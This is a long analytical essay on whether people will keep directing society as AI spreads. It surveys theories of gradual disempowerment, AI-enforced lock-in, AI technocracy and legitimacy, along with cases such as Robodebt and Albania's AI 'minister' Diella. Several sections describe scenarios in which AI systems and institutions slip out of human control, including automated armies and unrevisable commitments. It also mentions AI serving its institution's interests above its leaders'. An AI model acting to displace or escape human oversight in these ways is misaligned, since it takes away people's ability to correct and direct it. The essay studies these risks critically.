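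Dafoe's theory, which he called military-economic adaptationism, holds that military and economic competition confines the development of technology and society to a narrow range of paths. A state or firm can refuse a useful technology, but one that does tends to shrink, be conquered or end up copying its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues summarise the point by saying that each actor may be free for a time to make uncompetitive choices, but competition still determines the overall outcome.

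This can happen without anybody changing their mind. Suppose two groups of firms start with equal output, and only the first waits for human approval before acting on an AI system's advice. If the second group's output grows by 10% a year relative to the first's, it will make up about 92% of their combined output after 25 years. Few cautious firms will be left by then, even if all their managers still believe in caution.

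Competition is a better mechanism than the one Schelsky relied on because it does not require every problem to have a single best solution. It only requires some alternatives to be so disadvantageous that those who choose them do not last. Governments can still choose these alternatives, though perhaps only for a while.

Dafoe attached conditions to the theory, the most important of which is scale. In a single town or company over a few years, people's choices and quarrels explain most of what happens to a technology, as critics of technological determinism have always said. Across many states and long periods, competition explains more, so both explanations can be correct. The pressure also depends on how intense the competition is. Japan's Tokugawa rulers tightly restricted firearms and foreign trade for more than two centuries, and no stronger power made them stop until American warships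 arrived in 1853. That example supports Dafoe in the long run, but it also shows that a state facing little competition can resist the pressure for a long time.

We therefore cannot tell from the theory how long the capped country could keep its rule, because that would depend on how large the neighbour's advantage was and whether the neighbour was hostile. Keep The Future Human expects the pressure from AI to be strong everywhere, and gives the example of a chief executive whose competitors use AI advisers. The advice is repeatedly good, nobody in the company has time to work out why, and eventually the executive's job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead".

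This could begin before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people surrender their judgement when they use chatbots, points out that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. If teams do better when their human members stop using their judgement, work that matters to everyone could drift away from human values while people are still doing it.

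One reply to this premise is that people made the competition and can change it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger to an economy whose goal is endless growth. It proposes replacing that goal with enough for everyone within environmental limits, treating AI as common property, and favouring AI that works as a tool over AI that acts by itself. These are real choices, so the race is not inevitable. But a country that made them alone would be in the same position as the country with the cap. Rivals would have to change together, and whether governments and companies can keep such agreements is an empirical question.

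### Firms and states that no longer need people

If a country loses a race, the winners are still people, so the argument that nobody will rule has to show that the winners lose control as well. Kulveit and colleagues try to show this by asking why institutions serve people. One reason is explicit control, such as voting, boycotts and strikes. Another, which is easy to overlook because it has always been present, is that institutions need human work and so have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. If AI does the work instead, this second reason disappears and explicit control weakens too. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment, and it requires neither a sudden leap in AI's abilities nor any AI system that seeks power.

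They begin with the economy. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People can buy things because others need their work. If AI can do that work more cheaply, wages fall, and the economy has less reason to produce what people want. Strikes also achieve nothing if employers do not need the strikers. In the milder version, people live comfortably while most economic activity serves AI systems. In the severe version, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably.

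Culture has had a similar safeguard, because when an idea ruined the community that held it, the idea tended to disappear too. If AI writes, spreads and eventually reads most stories and arguments, a destructive idea could outlive its human believers. An early and fairly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

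States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with automated ones could remove that check. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the change might look inside a government office. Managers might cut human deliberation because it is slow and expensive compared with AI. Officials would then lose the skill to question AI's recommendations, which would make leaving decisions to AI seem even more sensible.

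Elections could continue throughout. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes politicians who all but promise voters that they will rubber-stamp their AI advisers' recommendations. In the story, the economy improves and people in many regions benefit. Voters would then have chosen Schelsky's empty shells themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to protect people from the economy, or on culture to restrain the state, often just moves the problem. For example, if the government pays an income to everyone who has lost a wage, they rely for their income on a government that no longer needs them.

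The comparison with oil is suggestive but does not prove a general rule. Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they do not need. Voting can evidently protect people the economy has little use for, at least while most other voters are still working and expect to grow old. Nobody has observed a state that needs no one's labour, so the premise extends a real tendency well beyond the cases that support it.

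### Technologies that could make the loss permanent

People have overthrown many governments that ignored them, and a society that regretted handing decisions to AI might take back control. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several technologies that could prevent this.

AI could help dictators keep power through mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It could process recordings and messages from a whole population and identify dissenters before they organised. Reliable lie detection would make it hard even to keep an opinion private. Dictators have always depended on supporters who might desert them, but a ruler with an automated army could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal system and use it to replace the whole force whenever its loyalty was in doubt.

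Commitments could also become much harder to break. Two countries could install AI systems in their automated armed forces to enforce a treaty, and the treaty might stay in force even after both regretted it. Critch and Tsimerman describe a worse case, in which leaders who want to look tough program "red lines" into their drone fleets. One fleet crosses a line, the other attacks automatically, and that attack crosses another line. The leaders could in principle call off the attacks, but this is difficult in practice and makes them look weak to their own voters.

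Shaping what people want has the deepest effect. Advances in neuroscience might allow religious believers to alter their own minds, and their children's, so that they could never doubt their faith. People changed in this way would not want a different future, even though they would be free to choose one.

These technologies differ in who they would leave in charge. A dictator with surveillance and a loyal robot army would still rule, so human control would continue, but by very few people. Such concentrated power is bad for nearly everyone, but it is not literal technocracy. Binding commitments and altered preferences come closer to a condition in which nobody rules, because people would be carrying out past decisions that no one could revise.

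The same tools could also support human direction. The country with the cap and its neighbour might each keep the rule against unreviewed designs if they could verify that the other was keeping it. Neither could then break the rule secretly, which would remove the pressure that threatened it.

### Who would lose power

The most detailed criticism of gradual disempowerment concerns who would own the machines. Tom Davidson, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people might stop earning wages, but argues that some people will still own the companies, the land and the computers. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to these owners, and if they do earn something, governments can tax it. Rob Wiblin raised a similar objection in an interview with a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, suggesting that humanity as a whole does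 not lose income as long as people own and operate the AI.

Davidson also finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power if truthful AI advisers warned them that it was about to happen. They are few, they would have every reason to act, and AI could help them reach an agreement. His view changes if AI is misaligned, meaning it does not reliably do what people want. He guesses that a future in which everybody loses power despite AI being aligned is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

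Jan Kulveit answered that someone can formally own something without controlling it. Medieval kings could spend the taxes collected for them, but today's king has almost no say over the money collected by Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kulveit also doubted that a few dozen people really control large states and companies. He thought the nominal leader of an institution is often more like its servant, and that AI working for the institution will put its interests above the leader's. As for an agreement among leaders, one of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that some would knowingly accept a bargain that kept them rich and powerful for a hundred years before AI took over. Their rivals might then have to accept similar bargains to keep up.

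A reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side fought a civil war and beheaded Charles I, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered it. The example is also weak support for literal technocracy, because the king's power went to other people, namely Parliament and ministers. To show that nobody would rule, Kulveit needs a case in which one group lost power and no other group gained it, and the history of monarchy does not provide one.

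Davidson's objection therefore considerably weakens the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is little comfort to anyone who is not an owner or a head of government. On his account, politics would still have power, but only a few people would make the decisions.

Davidson also made the best case he could for the opposite view. He imagined a world with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, where people prefer AI that flatters them, so truthful AI sells badly. Those who warn that human influence is shrinking seem to be attacking everyone else's way of life. Leaders come to believe their own justifications, and companies lose interest in research that would make their products look bad. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, because employees and governments would have strong reasons to keep some truthful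 systems for themselves. Still, the scenario shows that besides having access to good advice, leaders have to want it and trust their rivals enough to act on it.

### Whether people would resist

The main objection of 2026 comes from sociology. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment are a form of technological determinism, because they describe society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, with each loss of influence causing another.

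Workers have often resisted new machines. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička points out that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were, and that American screenwriters have already used a strike to demand rules on AI. He expects some people to become dependent on AI companies and defend them, while others lose their work and turn against them. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different courses because their institutions differ so much.

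His most original idea is the "social singularity", the point at which people react strongly enough to the AI they expect to change the course of its development. On this view, if many people expect AI to disempower humanity, their reaction could prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated parts of this. They thought that automated police might detect and stop unrest before it had any effect, and that countries which refused AI's economic benefits might become weak, leaving the strongest economies in the places where people had the least influence. But they believe that people can still intervene, and they propose taxes on AI income, mandatory human oversight and new democratic procedures, so they are not strict determinists. Jedlička regards the all-powerful police as an assumption, but he concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen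 the existing order, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

Resistance might fail, and it becomes less likely to succeed as AI takes over the work, because strikes depend on employers needing workers and mutinies depend on governments needing soldiers. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the years before people become dispensable and much weaker for the years afterwards, the period that matters for the claim that the loss could not be undone.

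### Whether human direction would be suspended or ended

Human direction is suspended if people have stopped choosing society's course but could start again, and it has ended if they could not start again. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. Permanent disempowerment requires both that people have lost meaningful influence and that no realistic means of restoring it will ever exist.

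Suppose the country in the example gives in and lifts its cap. Three years later, its factories use thousands of materials that nobody has studied, and its people have stopped directing this part of their future. Whether they could resume depends on the obstacle. If nobody understands the new factories any more, a generation of training might restore the knowledge. If the economy would shrink by a third without the unstudied materials, the loss would be terrible, but a determined government could accept it. If an automated security force would prevent anyone from shutting the factories down, and nobody has the authority or the means to command that force, then people have lost the ability to resume control.

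Most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe would produce the first two obstacles. Dependence, lost skills and competition make it hard to take control back, and harder the longer people wait. Only enforcement technologies and the alteration of preferences would make it impossible, and the claim that these will work perfectly and indefinitely is the least supported part of the argument. Many past regimes fell because soldiers changed sides, and others because officials or workers stopped cooperating. These cases show what people can do when a ruler needs them, so they do not settle whether people could take control back from AI.

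People inside a country would also find it hard to tell which condition it was in. Ministers who approve whatever AI recommends might believe that they could refuse at any time, and they might be right. They could find out only by reimposing the cap for a month and seeing whether the factories complied.

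## The view that AI would govern better than people

In accounts of gradual disempowerment, human influence shrinks without anyone wanting it to, but people might also hand power to AI on purpose. Some writers argue that AI could make better policy than politicians do, and that people would then have good reason to let it. This arrangement is an AI technocracy. Its defenders claim that much of politics would be unneeded, not that politics has become powerless. Howard Scott's engineers made a similar claim in the 1930s, but they wanted engineers rather than machines to take over the work.

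### The governing machine of 1948

In December 1948 the French Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed *Cybernetics*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's book on control and communication, in *Le Monde*. Dubarle wondered whether a machine might one day make up for the obvious failings of politicians. His "governing machine" (*machine à gouverner*) would gather information on production and markets, estimate how people were likely to react, and work out the best policy for the state. The prospect worried him more than it attracted him. Such predictions hold only while people behave as expected, and he thought a state could ensure this either by keeping most people ignorant or by relying on their willingness to leave decisions to a privileged few. He thought a world state run this way would make the all-powerful sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* seem like a pleasant joke.

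Wiener answered in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that he feared a person or small group would use the machine to control everyone else. He did not expect it to take power by itself, because it was far too crude to allow for the variety of human behaviour. He also compared relying on a decision-making machine to the old stories in which people get exactly what they wished for and regret it. Machines are no longer so crude, so that part of his answer is now less convincing. His worries about who owns the machine and who words its instructions apply to every later proposal.

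### Sætra's shallow defence

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), the Norwegian political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra assumed that an AI system would work well and asked what would still be wrong with using it to govern. His argument has three premises.

1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and finding these values is the first purpose of politics.
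2. It should put into effect the policies that come out best by this standard.
3. AI is better than people at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic questions.

Sætra provisionally concludes that AI should have the power to discover and enact policy. He calls his defence of this view shallow because it is incomplete until it has survived objections, and because he leaves several aside, including bias, surveillance and the loss of personal freedom.

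To keep technical doubts out of the discussion, Sætra replaces AI with a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns a policy. Rigorous tests show that its policies achieve the goals much better than human experts' policies do, and nobody has found a major error. Nobody can work out how it reasons, even afterwards. Suppose a government asks the box to halve deaths on country roads without spending more. The box returns 900 new speed limits, plans for 40 junctions and a later start to the school day, a combination that no traffic engineer had thought of. The government follows the plan and deaths fall by half. Sætra asks whether a society that owned such a box should use it.

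Sætra's real examples were modest. A program called the AI Economist produced tax policies that raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulation. The WeBuildAI project invited people to help design the algorithm for a service that transports donated food. The service became more efficient, and people came to see it as fairer. Sætra did not believe that the AI of 2020 could support a full technocracy, and wrote that readers could treat his paper as null and void until the third premise came true.

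### Five objections

Aristotle held that humans are political animals, who realise their nature only by taking part in governing themselves. If he was right, people governed by a machine would lose something they need, even if it made good policy. Sætra replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that people who prefer comfort and leisure might welcome the change. He also asks how many citizens are politically active today, and argues that for most of them, AI would take over decisions that bureaucrats make now. The point is fair, but it leaves out the option of becoming active. Someone who has never attended a council meeting may go to one when the council wants to close her daughter's school.

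A related objection is that people will not regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it, however good its decisions are. Sætra points out that not everyone ties legitimacy to participation. Hobbes based it on a contract that gives people security, and others judge democracy purely by its results. Sætra adds that citizens of an AI technocracy would be more equal than they are now, because everyone could debate society's values and nobody could make policy. He thinks politics might become easier to join if it dealt only with basic values. That seems optimistic, because people often discover what they value by arguing about a particular road or school, and they can agree on fairness in general but disagree about who should pay.

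Many people also think that machines should not make decisions affecting lives and wellbeing, because such decisions need compassion and moral judgement. Sætra argues that this rule, taken literally, would forbid even brake assistance in cars, as well as the existing use of AI in decisions about loans and bail. He adds that power cannot corrupt a machine that has no morals, and that nobody tests human politicians for morality before they take office. He concludes that the real problem is who bears responsibility. The comparison with brakes is weak, though, because everyone in the car wants it to stop in time, whereas a tax policy takes money from some people and gives it to others.

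Sætra replies to the objection about transparency that people should judge the machine by its results. Politicians already rely on economists whose methods they cannot follow, and they care more about what a tax reform will do than about how the economists arrived at it. A machine whose reasoning people could fully follow might govern no better than they do. The police count deaths every year, so results are a good test of the road plan. They are a poor test of a pension reform that takes forty years to work, or of a foreign policy that may have prevented a war, since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

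The last objection is that somebody must answer for mistakes. Politicians answer for their civil servants because they are supposed to control them, and Sætra concedes that they would not control an AI technocrat in the same way. He suggests holding its makers legally responsible or appointing a human council to supervise it. He calls such a council a vital precondition but admits that few people have the skills to sit on it. Even skilled members could check only whether the machine was reaching its goals, because its reasoning is assumed to be too complex for them to understand.

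### Who sets the goals

Sætra defends the arrangement only if people keep the power to decide, through a democratic process, what their fundamental values are and what a good society would look like. They must also be able to supervise the system, step in when it fails and scale it back. He recalls that many machine-learning models trained on normal behaviour had problems when Covid-19 changed what people did. He also accepts that putting AI in power means, to some extent, putting its makers in power, and that most of them seek profit.

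An AI technocracy that met these conditions would be a form of delegated expertise on an enormous scale, with machines as the specialists. It would not be a literal technocracy, because people would choose the direction and could take the task back, as a legislature can with a central bank. It would move towards literal technocracy if people formally kept these powers but could no longer use them, for example because nobody remembered how to run a tax system without AI.

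It is less clear that goals and policies can be separated as fully as the condition requires. In the road example, the government asked for fewer deaths at no extra cost, and the box moved the start of the school day to ten o'clock. Parents who start work at eight now have to pay for childcare, which the box did not take into account because the government had not mentioned it. To avoid such surprises, the government would have to list everything anybody cares about and state how much each item matters relative to the others, which is already a large part of making policy.

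Even with only two goals, the choice of policy can depend on how they are weighted. The designers of the AI Economist scored tax policies by multiplying productivity by equality. Suppose one policy gives a productivity of 100 and an equality of 0.5, where 1 means equal incomes, and another gives 80 and 0.7. The second policy scores higher, at 56 against 50. If the designers had given equality less weight by using its square root, the first would have scored higher, at about 71 against 67. Both formulas favour productivity and equality, so a society that had agreed to value both would still have to choose between the formulas. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to a handbook, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) write that there is no established science for determining what goal to optimise. They add that some researchers doubt whether anyone should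 optimise a society at all, because a single measure leaves out too much.

Sætra says that technical issues are also political, and he likes WeBuildAI because it gave ordinary people a say in the design. If citizens had a similar say over the formulas for taxes, hospitals and roads, that would meet his condition. They would also be doing much of what parliaments do now, with AI working out the consequences.

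### Whether democracy would still be worth having

In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Ted Lechterman drops Sætra's condition and imagines an AI ruler, the "algocrat", that follows its own judgements about justice and the common good. It would have analysed everything available in digital form, including the works of Confucius, medical databases and restaurant menus. It would know what citizens want but could disregard wishes based on confusion or hatred.

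Lechterman uses the algocrat to test people's reasons for valuing democracy. Instrumentalists value it for its results, because democracies tend to respect human rights, settle conflicts peacefully and become prosperous. If an algocrat reliably did better in all these respects, he argues, a consistent instrumentalist would have a moral obligation to hand over power. Many instrumentalists would answer that current AI systems are biased and easy to hack, but this objection holds only until engineers fix those faults.

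Other philosophers value democracy because it treats people as equals, whereas monarchy and oligarchy imply that some people are wiser or worthier than the rest. Lechterman doubts that this defence works against an algocrat, which would not be a member of society or enjoy privileges. But somebody would have to maintain the algocrat, supply its electricity and decide when it needed correcting, and those people would have more power than their neighbours, as Wiener feared. The egalitarian defence fails only under a literal technocracy, in which nobody can control the machine.

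Another defence of democracy appeals to self-determination. Laws made by an algocrat would not come from the citizens' own agency, so citizens might feel alienated from their society even if the laws served them well. Lechterman thinks this argument has some merit but is unsure how strong it is, since many people might accept some alienation in return for much less injustice. He leaves open whether democracy would be obsolete or whether its defenders have yet to find their best argument.

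The Irish legal philosopher John Danaher was more pessimistic in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). He defined algocracy as any system in which algorithms structure public decisions, so his argument applies to systems far more limited than a perfect ruler. He modelled it on David Estlund's discussion of rule by the wise. If some outcomes are better than others, and some people are better at recognising them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Danaher replaced the wise with algorithms. Algorithms might make better decisions, but people could neither take part in making those decisions nor understand them, and Danaher held that public decisions need both to be legitimate.

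Danaher considered two responses to algorithmic decision-making. People could resist it, but they would lose its benefits, which might include saved lives. Or they could accommodate it by adding human reviewers, improving human intelligence or forming partnerships between people and algorithms. He doubted that any of these accommodations would let people continue to follow what the algorithms were doing.

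Sætra answers this worry by saying that existing governments are also hard to understand. Danaher had already rejected that reply, arguing that an existing fault does not justify a more serious one. Danaher's argument is stronger, because citizens can challenge a secretive official. A court can order the official to give reasons, and an inquiry can compare those reasons with the official's letters.

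### Robodebt

Australia has had an inquiry of this kind, into a scheme for recovering welfare payments known as Robodebt. The scheme used data matching and simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it did automate decisions about who owed the state money.

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government compared what people on benefits had reported earning with their tax records. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax records often showed only a yearly total, so the government divided the total by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. For example, a student who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed a benefit for the other half, had a yearly income of A$26,000. That averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation showed her earning A$13,000 while on benefits. She would receive a letter asking her to explain the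 difference, and if she could not find her old payslips, the government would say she owed a debt. By late 2016 the automated system was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of discrepancies officials had previously investigated in a year.

In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

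In July 2023, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way did not fit the law, but the cabinet approved the scheme in 2015 without hearing of that advice. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies. Members of an appeals tribunal began ruling against individual debts in 2017, but the department neither appealed nor changed its method.

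People were still held to account, although slowly. The state paid, Holmes referred people for possible prosecution or disciplinary action, and the Public Service Commission found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials had broken its code of conduct.

Robodebt weakens the case for Sætra's confidence in supervision. It does not refute his third premise, since a capable AI would hardly have made this mistake. Lawyers and tribunal members had seen the fault, which anyone with a payslip could understand, but ending the scheme still took about four years because the government was counting on the savings. A council in charge of a decision box would face the same pressure, and it would be unable to check the box's decisions.

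### Albania's AI minister

Nobody has yet elected an AI. Lechterman mentions two chatbot candidates: Alisa, which challenged Vladimir Putin in 2018, and SAM in New Zealand. He thinks their promoters underestimated the job, which includes bargaining over laws and managing staff as well as answering voters' questions.

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, the avatar of a woman in traditional costume, as minister of state for artificial intelligence, in charge of overseeing public procurement, according to EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies. Diella had started as a government chatbot that January. Rama promised that decisions on tenders would leave the ministries and pass "into the hands of Diella", and that the process would be "100% incorruptible", as IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama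 unveils fourth-term cabinet* reported.

A week later the avatar appeared on a screen in parliament. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes it as saying that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Presumably a person wrote that line. The actor who gave Diella its face told DW that she had sometimes worried about what her digital double would say, especially in parliament.

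Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that had put Diella in the government. On 8 October 2026 the court refused by a majority. It held that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is accountable for them. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) prints the court's full statement.

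The court published its reasons a month later. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as a program without legal capacity, a tool for processing tender data. Since Diella is not legally a minister, the rules on who may become one do not apply, and the court had no appointment to review. It found that the disputed provisions affect only the prime minister. Two judges would have struck the provisions down. The opposition lost largely because the court agreed with it that an AI system cannot hold office. Diella keeps the title but has no powers of its own, and Rama and his ministers are responsible for how the government uses it.

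Diella's role in procurement is also much smaller than Rama first promised. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, a government notice, reports that in 2026 the economy minister set a goal of bringing AI into procurement by autumn 2027. When Rama presented a new procurement model during preparations for the next budget, he said the government was ready to start building the electronic system. The agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* explains that Diella is to collect information about each firm from more than 40 public registers. It is also meant to oversee the drafting of specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids, while people still make the decisions. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, a law firm's analysis, likewise describes a human procurement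 expert who reviews every recommendation before it becomes official.

Even if an AI system cannot take bribes, its integrity depends on the people who can change its code. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the National Agency for the Information Society, which developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports that prosecutors have seized or want to seize assets worth more than €40 million. Tirana Times reported that the agency's director and her deputy were placed under house arrest. The accusations concern the agency's own purchases and do not show that anyone tampered with Diella.

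### What surveys show

Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31% in Britain, 40% in the United States and above 75% in China. CNBC reported at the time that the researchers, from IE University in Spain, had questioned 2,769 people in 11 countries. That is an average of about 250 per country, so a national figure could easily be wrong by six percentage points.

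The wording of the question matters more than the sample size. The researchers asked how people would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Someone who only wanted fewer politicians could have said yes, and the remaining members would still have been human and answerable to voters. In 2019 the same university asked Europeans about letting AI make important decisions about running their country, and only about 25% were in favour. Opinions may have changed in two years, but the milder proposal in the later survey probably explains part of the difference. Few respondents to either survey had ever used a capable AI system, since both took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

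In a 2020 experiment on legitimacy, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich told 572 people about ways the European Union might make decisions: by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. The participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. They rated the quality of the process and the results about equally whether politicians decided alone or with AI, but tended to regard AI deciding alone as illegitimate. This supports the objection that people will not accept a government in which they have no part, although the experiment did not test Sætra's proposal, in which citizens would set the goals before AI chose the policies.

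## The view that people and institutions still steer technology

An AI technocracy would begin with people handing over power, so even its defenders assume that people have this power to give. Many historians and sociologists of technology would agree. They reject literal technocracy because they think technology has always followed human choices, and that it looks like an independent force mainly to people who had no part in those choices. Other writers fear that AI could take away most people's say, but they also reject literal technocracy, because some people would still own the machines and give the orders.

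### Designs that settle arguments

Winner thought large technical systems change people's goals, but he also wrote one of the best-known essays on how people use technology to get their way. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) he described cases in which the design of a device "becomes a way of settling an issue in a particular community". In the mid-1880s, for example, the McCormick reaper factory in Chicago spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines while it was fighting the moulders' union. The machines made worse castings than the skilled moulders had, and at a higher cost, but unskilled men could run them. The company abandoned the machines after three years, by which time it had broken the union.

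Someone who believed that efficiency decides which machines people use would not have predicted that purchase. The purchase is a better example than the one that made the essay famous, the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses wanted the bridges low to keep out buses, and with them poor and Black New Yorkers. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later pointed out that the law already kept buses off the parkways, so the height of the bridges can't have made much difference.

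A design can also determine who gets what without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that only large farms could afford, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner found no plot against small farmers, but the researchers could have worked on something that small farms could use.

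Winner called some technologies inherently political because they seem to require a particular kind of rule. Even an otherwise democratic state needs a strict chain of command for an atomic bomb. If AI is like the moulding machines, people could build it in different ways that give power to different groups. If it is like the bomb, the main choice is whether to have it at all, and much of the political arrangement follows from that.

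### How the bicycle got its shape

In the 1980s the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker turned case studies of this kind into a method, which they called the social construction of technology. The researcher lists the groups that care about a device, asks what problem each group sees in it, and traces how the disagreement ended. Early on, several designs may compete because the groups want different things. Later the groups settle on one design, and people forget there was a dispute.

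Their main case was the bicycle. The pedals on the high-wheeled bicycles of the 1870s turned the front wheel directly, so a wheel 1.4 metres across carried the rider about 4.4 metres with each turn. Young sportsmen liked these machines because they were fast and took courage to ride. Women, who were expected to ride in long skirts, and older men saw them as dangerous because they threw people over the handlebars. Manufacturers tried to attract these riders with tricycles and then with low "safety" bicycles driven by a chain. The chain could turn a wheel half the size twice for each turn of the pedals, so the rider travelled just as far while sitting much closer to the ground.

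People's idea of what the air tyre was for changed as the bicycle developed. John Boyd Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Sportsmen, who were not troubled by vibration, laughed at the tyre, but they wanted it for speed once bicycles fitted with it began to win races. Pinch and Bijker calculated that the safety bicycle took 19 years, from 1879 to 1898, to become the standard design.

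A determinist would be partly right to say that the better bicycle won. The chain and the air tyre made bicycles both faster and safer, and a race is a very direct form of competition. But for years the groups disagreed about what made a bicycle better, and manufacturers had a reason to develop a safer one only because women and older men might buy it.

Winner raised a different objection in 1993, that researchers using the method study the groups that had a say in a design and overlook those that had none but may have to live with the result. This is a serious weakness if the method is used to explain AI, since very few people have any say in how companies design the largest models.

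### Societies that took other technical paths

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected counterexamples to the view, common among determinists, that any society that develops far enough will arrive at much the same technologies. His *No True Scotland* mentions Cahokia, a powerful and strongly hierarchical society in North America that had no writing. It also cites Silbury Hill in England, a mound similar in age and volume to the pyramids of Giza, which people living close to subsistence built without a state to organise them.

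The title refers to the reply Maas expects from determinists, that such places were never true technological civilisations. He thinks this reply makes their theory impossible to test. If a civilisation is by definition a society with roads and stone monuments, it is circular to argue that all civilisations end up building them. The surviving evidence is also biased. In the second century the Kushans built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall near modern Peshawar, but lightning burned them down completely.

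The economic historian Robert Heilbroner gave the most serious version of the reply. He argued that capitalism acts on technology as an "economic force field", which makes the path of nineteenth-century American technology much easier to explain than that of ancient China. Maas answers that nobody can say with confidence which older paths were dead ends, because historians still disagree about what made the industrial revolution possible. Some credit cheap coal, while others credit the printing press or a culture of improvement.

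This answer is a reason to study premodern societies, but it does not refute Heilbroner's main claim, because the force field may well act on every country today. Maas himself accepts that we can learn more from recent societies and that competition can matter a great deal. His examples support the modest conclusion that more than one set of techniques can sustain a complex society. They do not show how long a society could keep its own techniques while bordering a modern rival, which is the situation Dafoe's theory addresses.

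### Slow adoption and institutional control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most influential argument that people will keep control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI with electricity and the internet. They argued that its effects, though not small, would take decades to arrive, and that people and institutions would shape them along the way.

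They distinguish several steps that forecasts often treat as one: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations eventually change how they work. The early steps can be very fast while the later ones stay slow. Their main precedent is electric power. A factory around 1900 typically had one steam engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work, a change that took about forty years and required new skills and new ways of managing.

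In fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill people, regulation slows adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's abilities from its power to act on them. For example, a program that could run a hospital's pharmacy cannot order drugs until someone connects it to the supplier and the hospital's accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, much as factory workers went from lifting loads to operating machines that lift them.

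People who hold this view doubt that competition will force everyone to abandon caution. Among self-driving car companies, Uber sold its programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis after a serious accident, while the more careful Waymo expanded. Customers and regulators can therefore reward safety, but they could do so here because the accidents happened in public and it was clear whose cars were involved. When an army buys a faster but less reliable weapon, the weapon doesn't undergo a similar public test.

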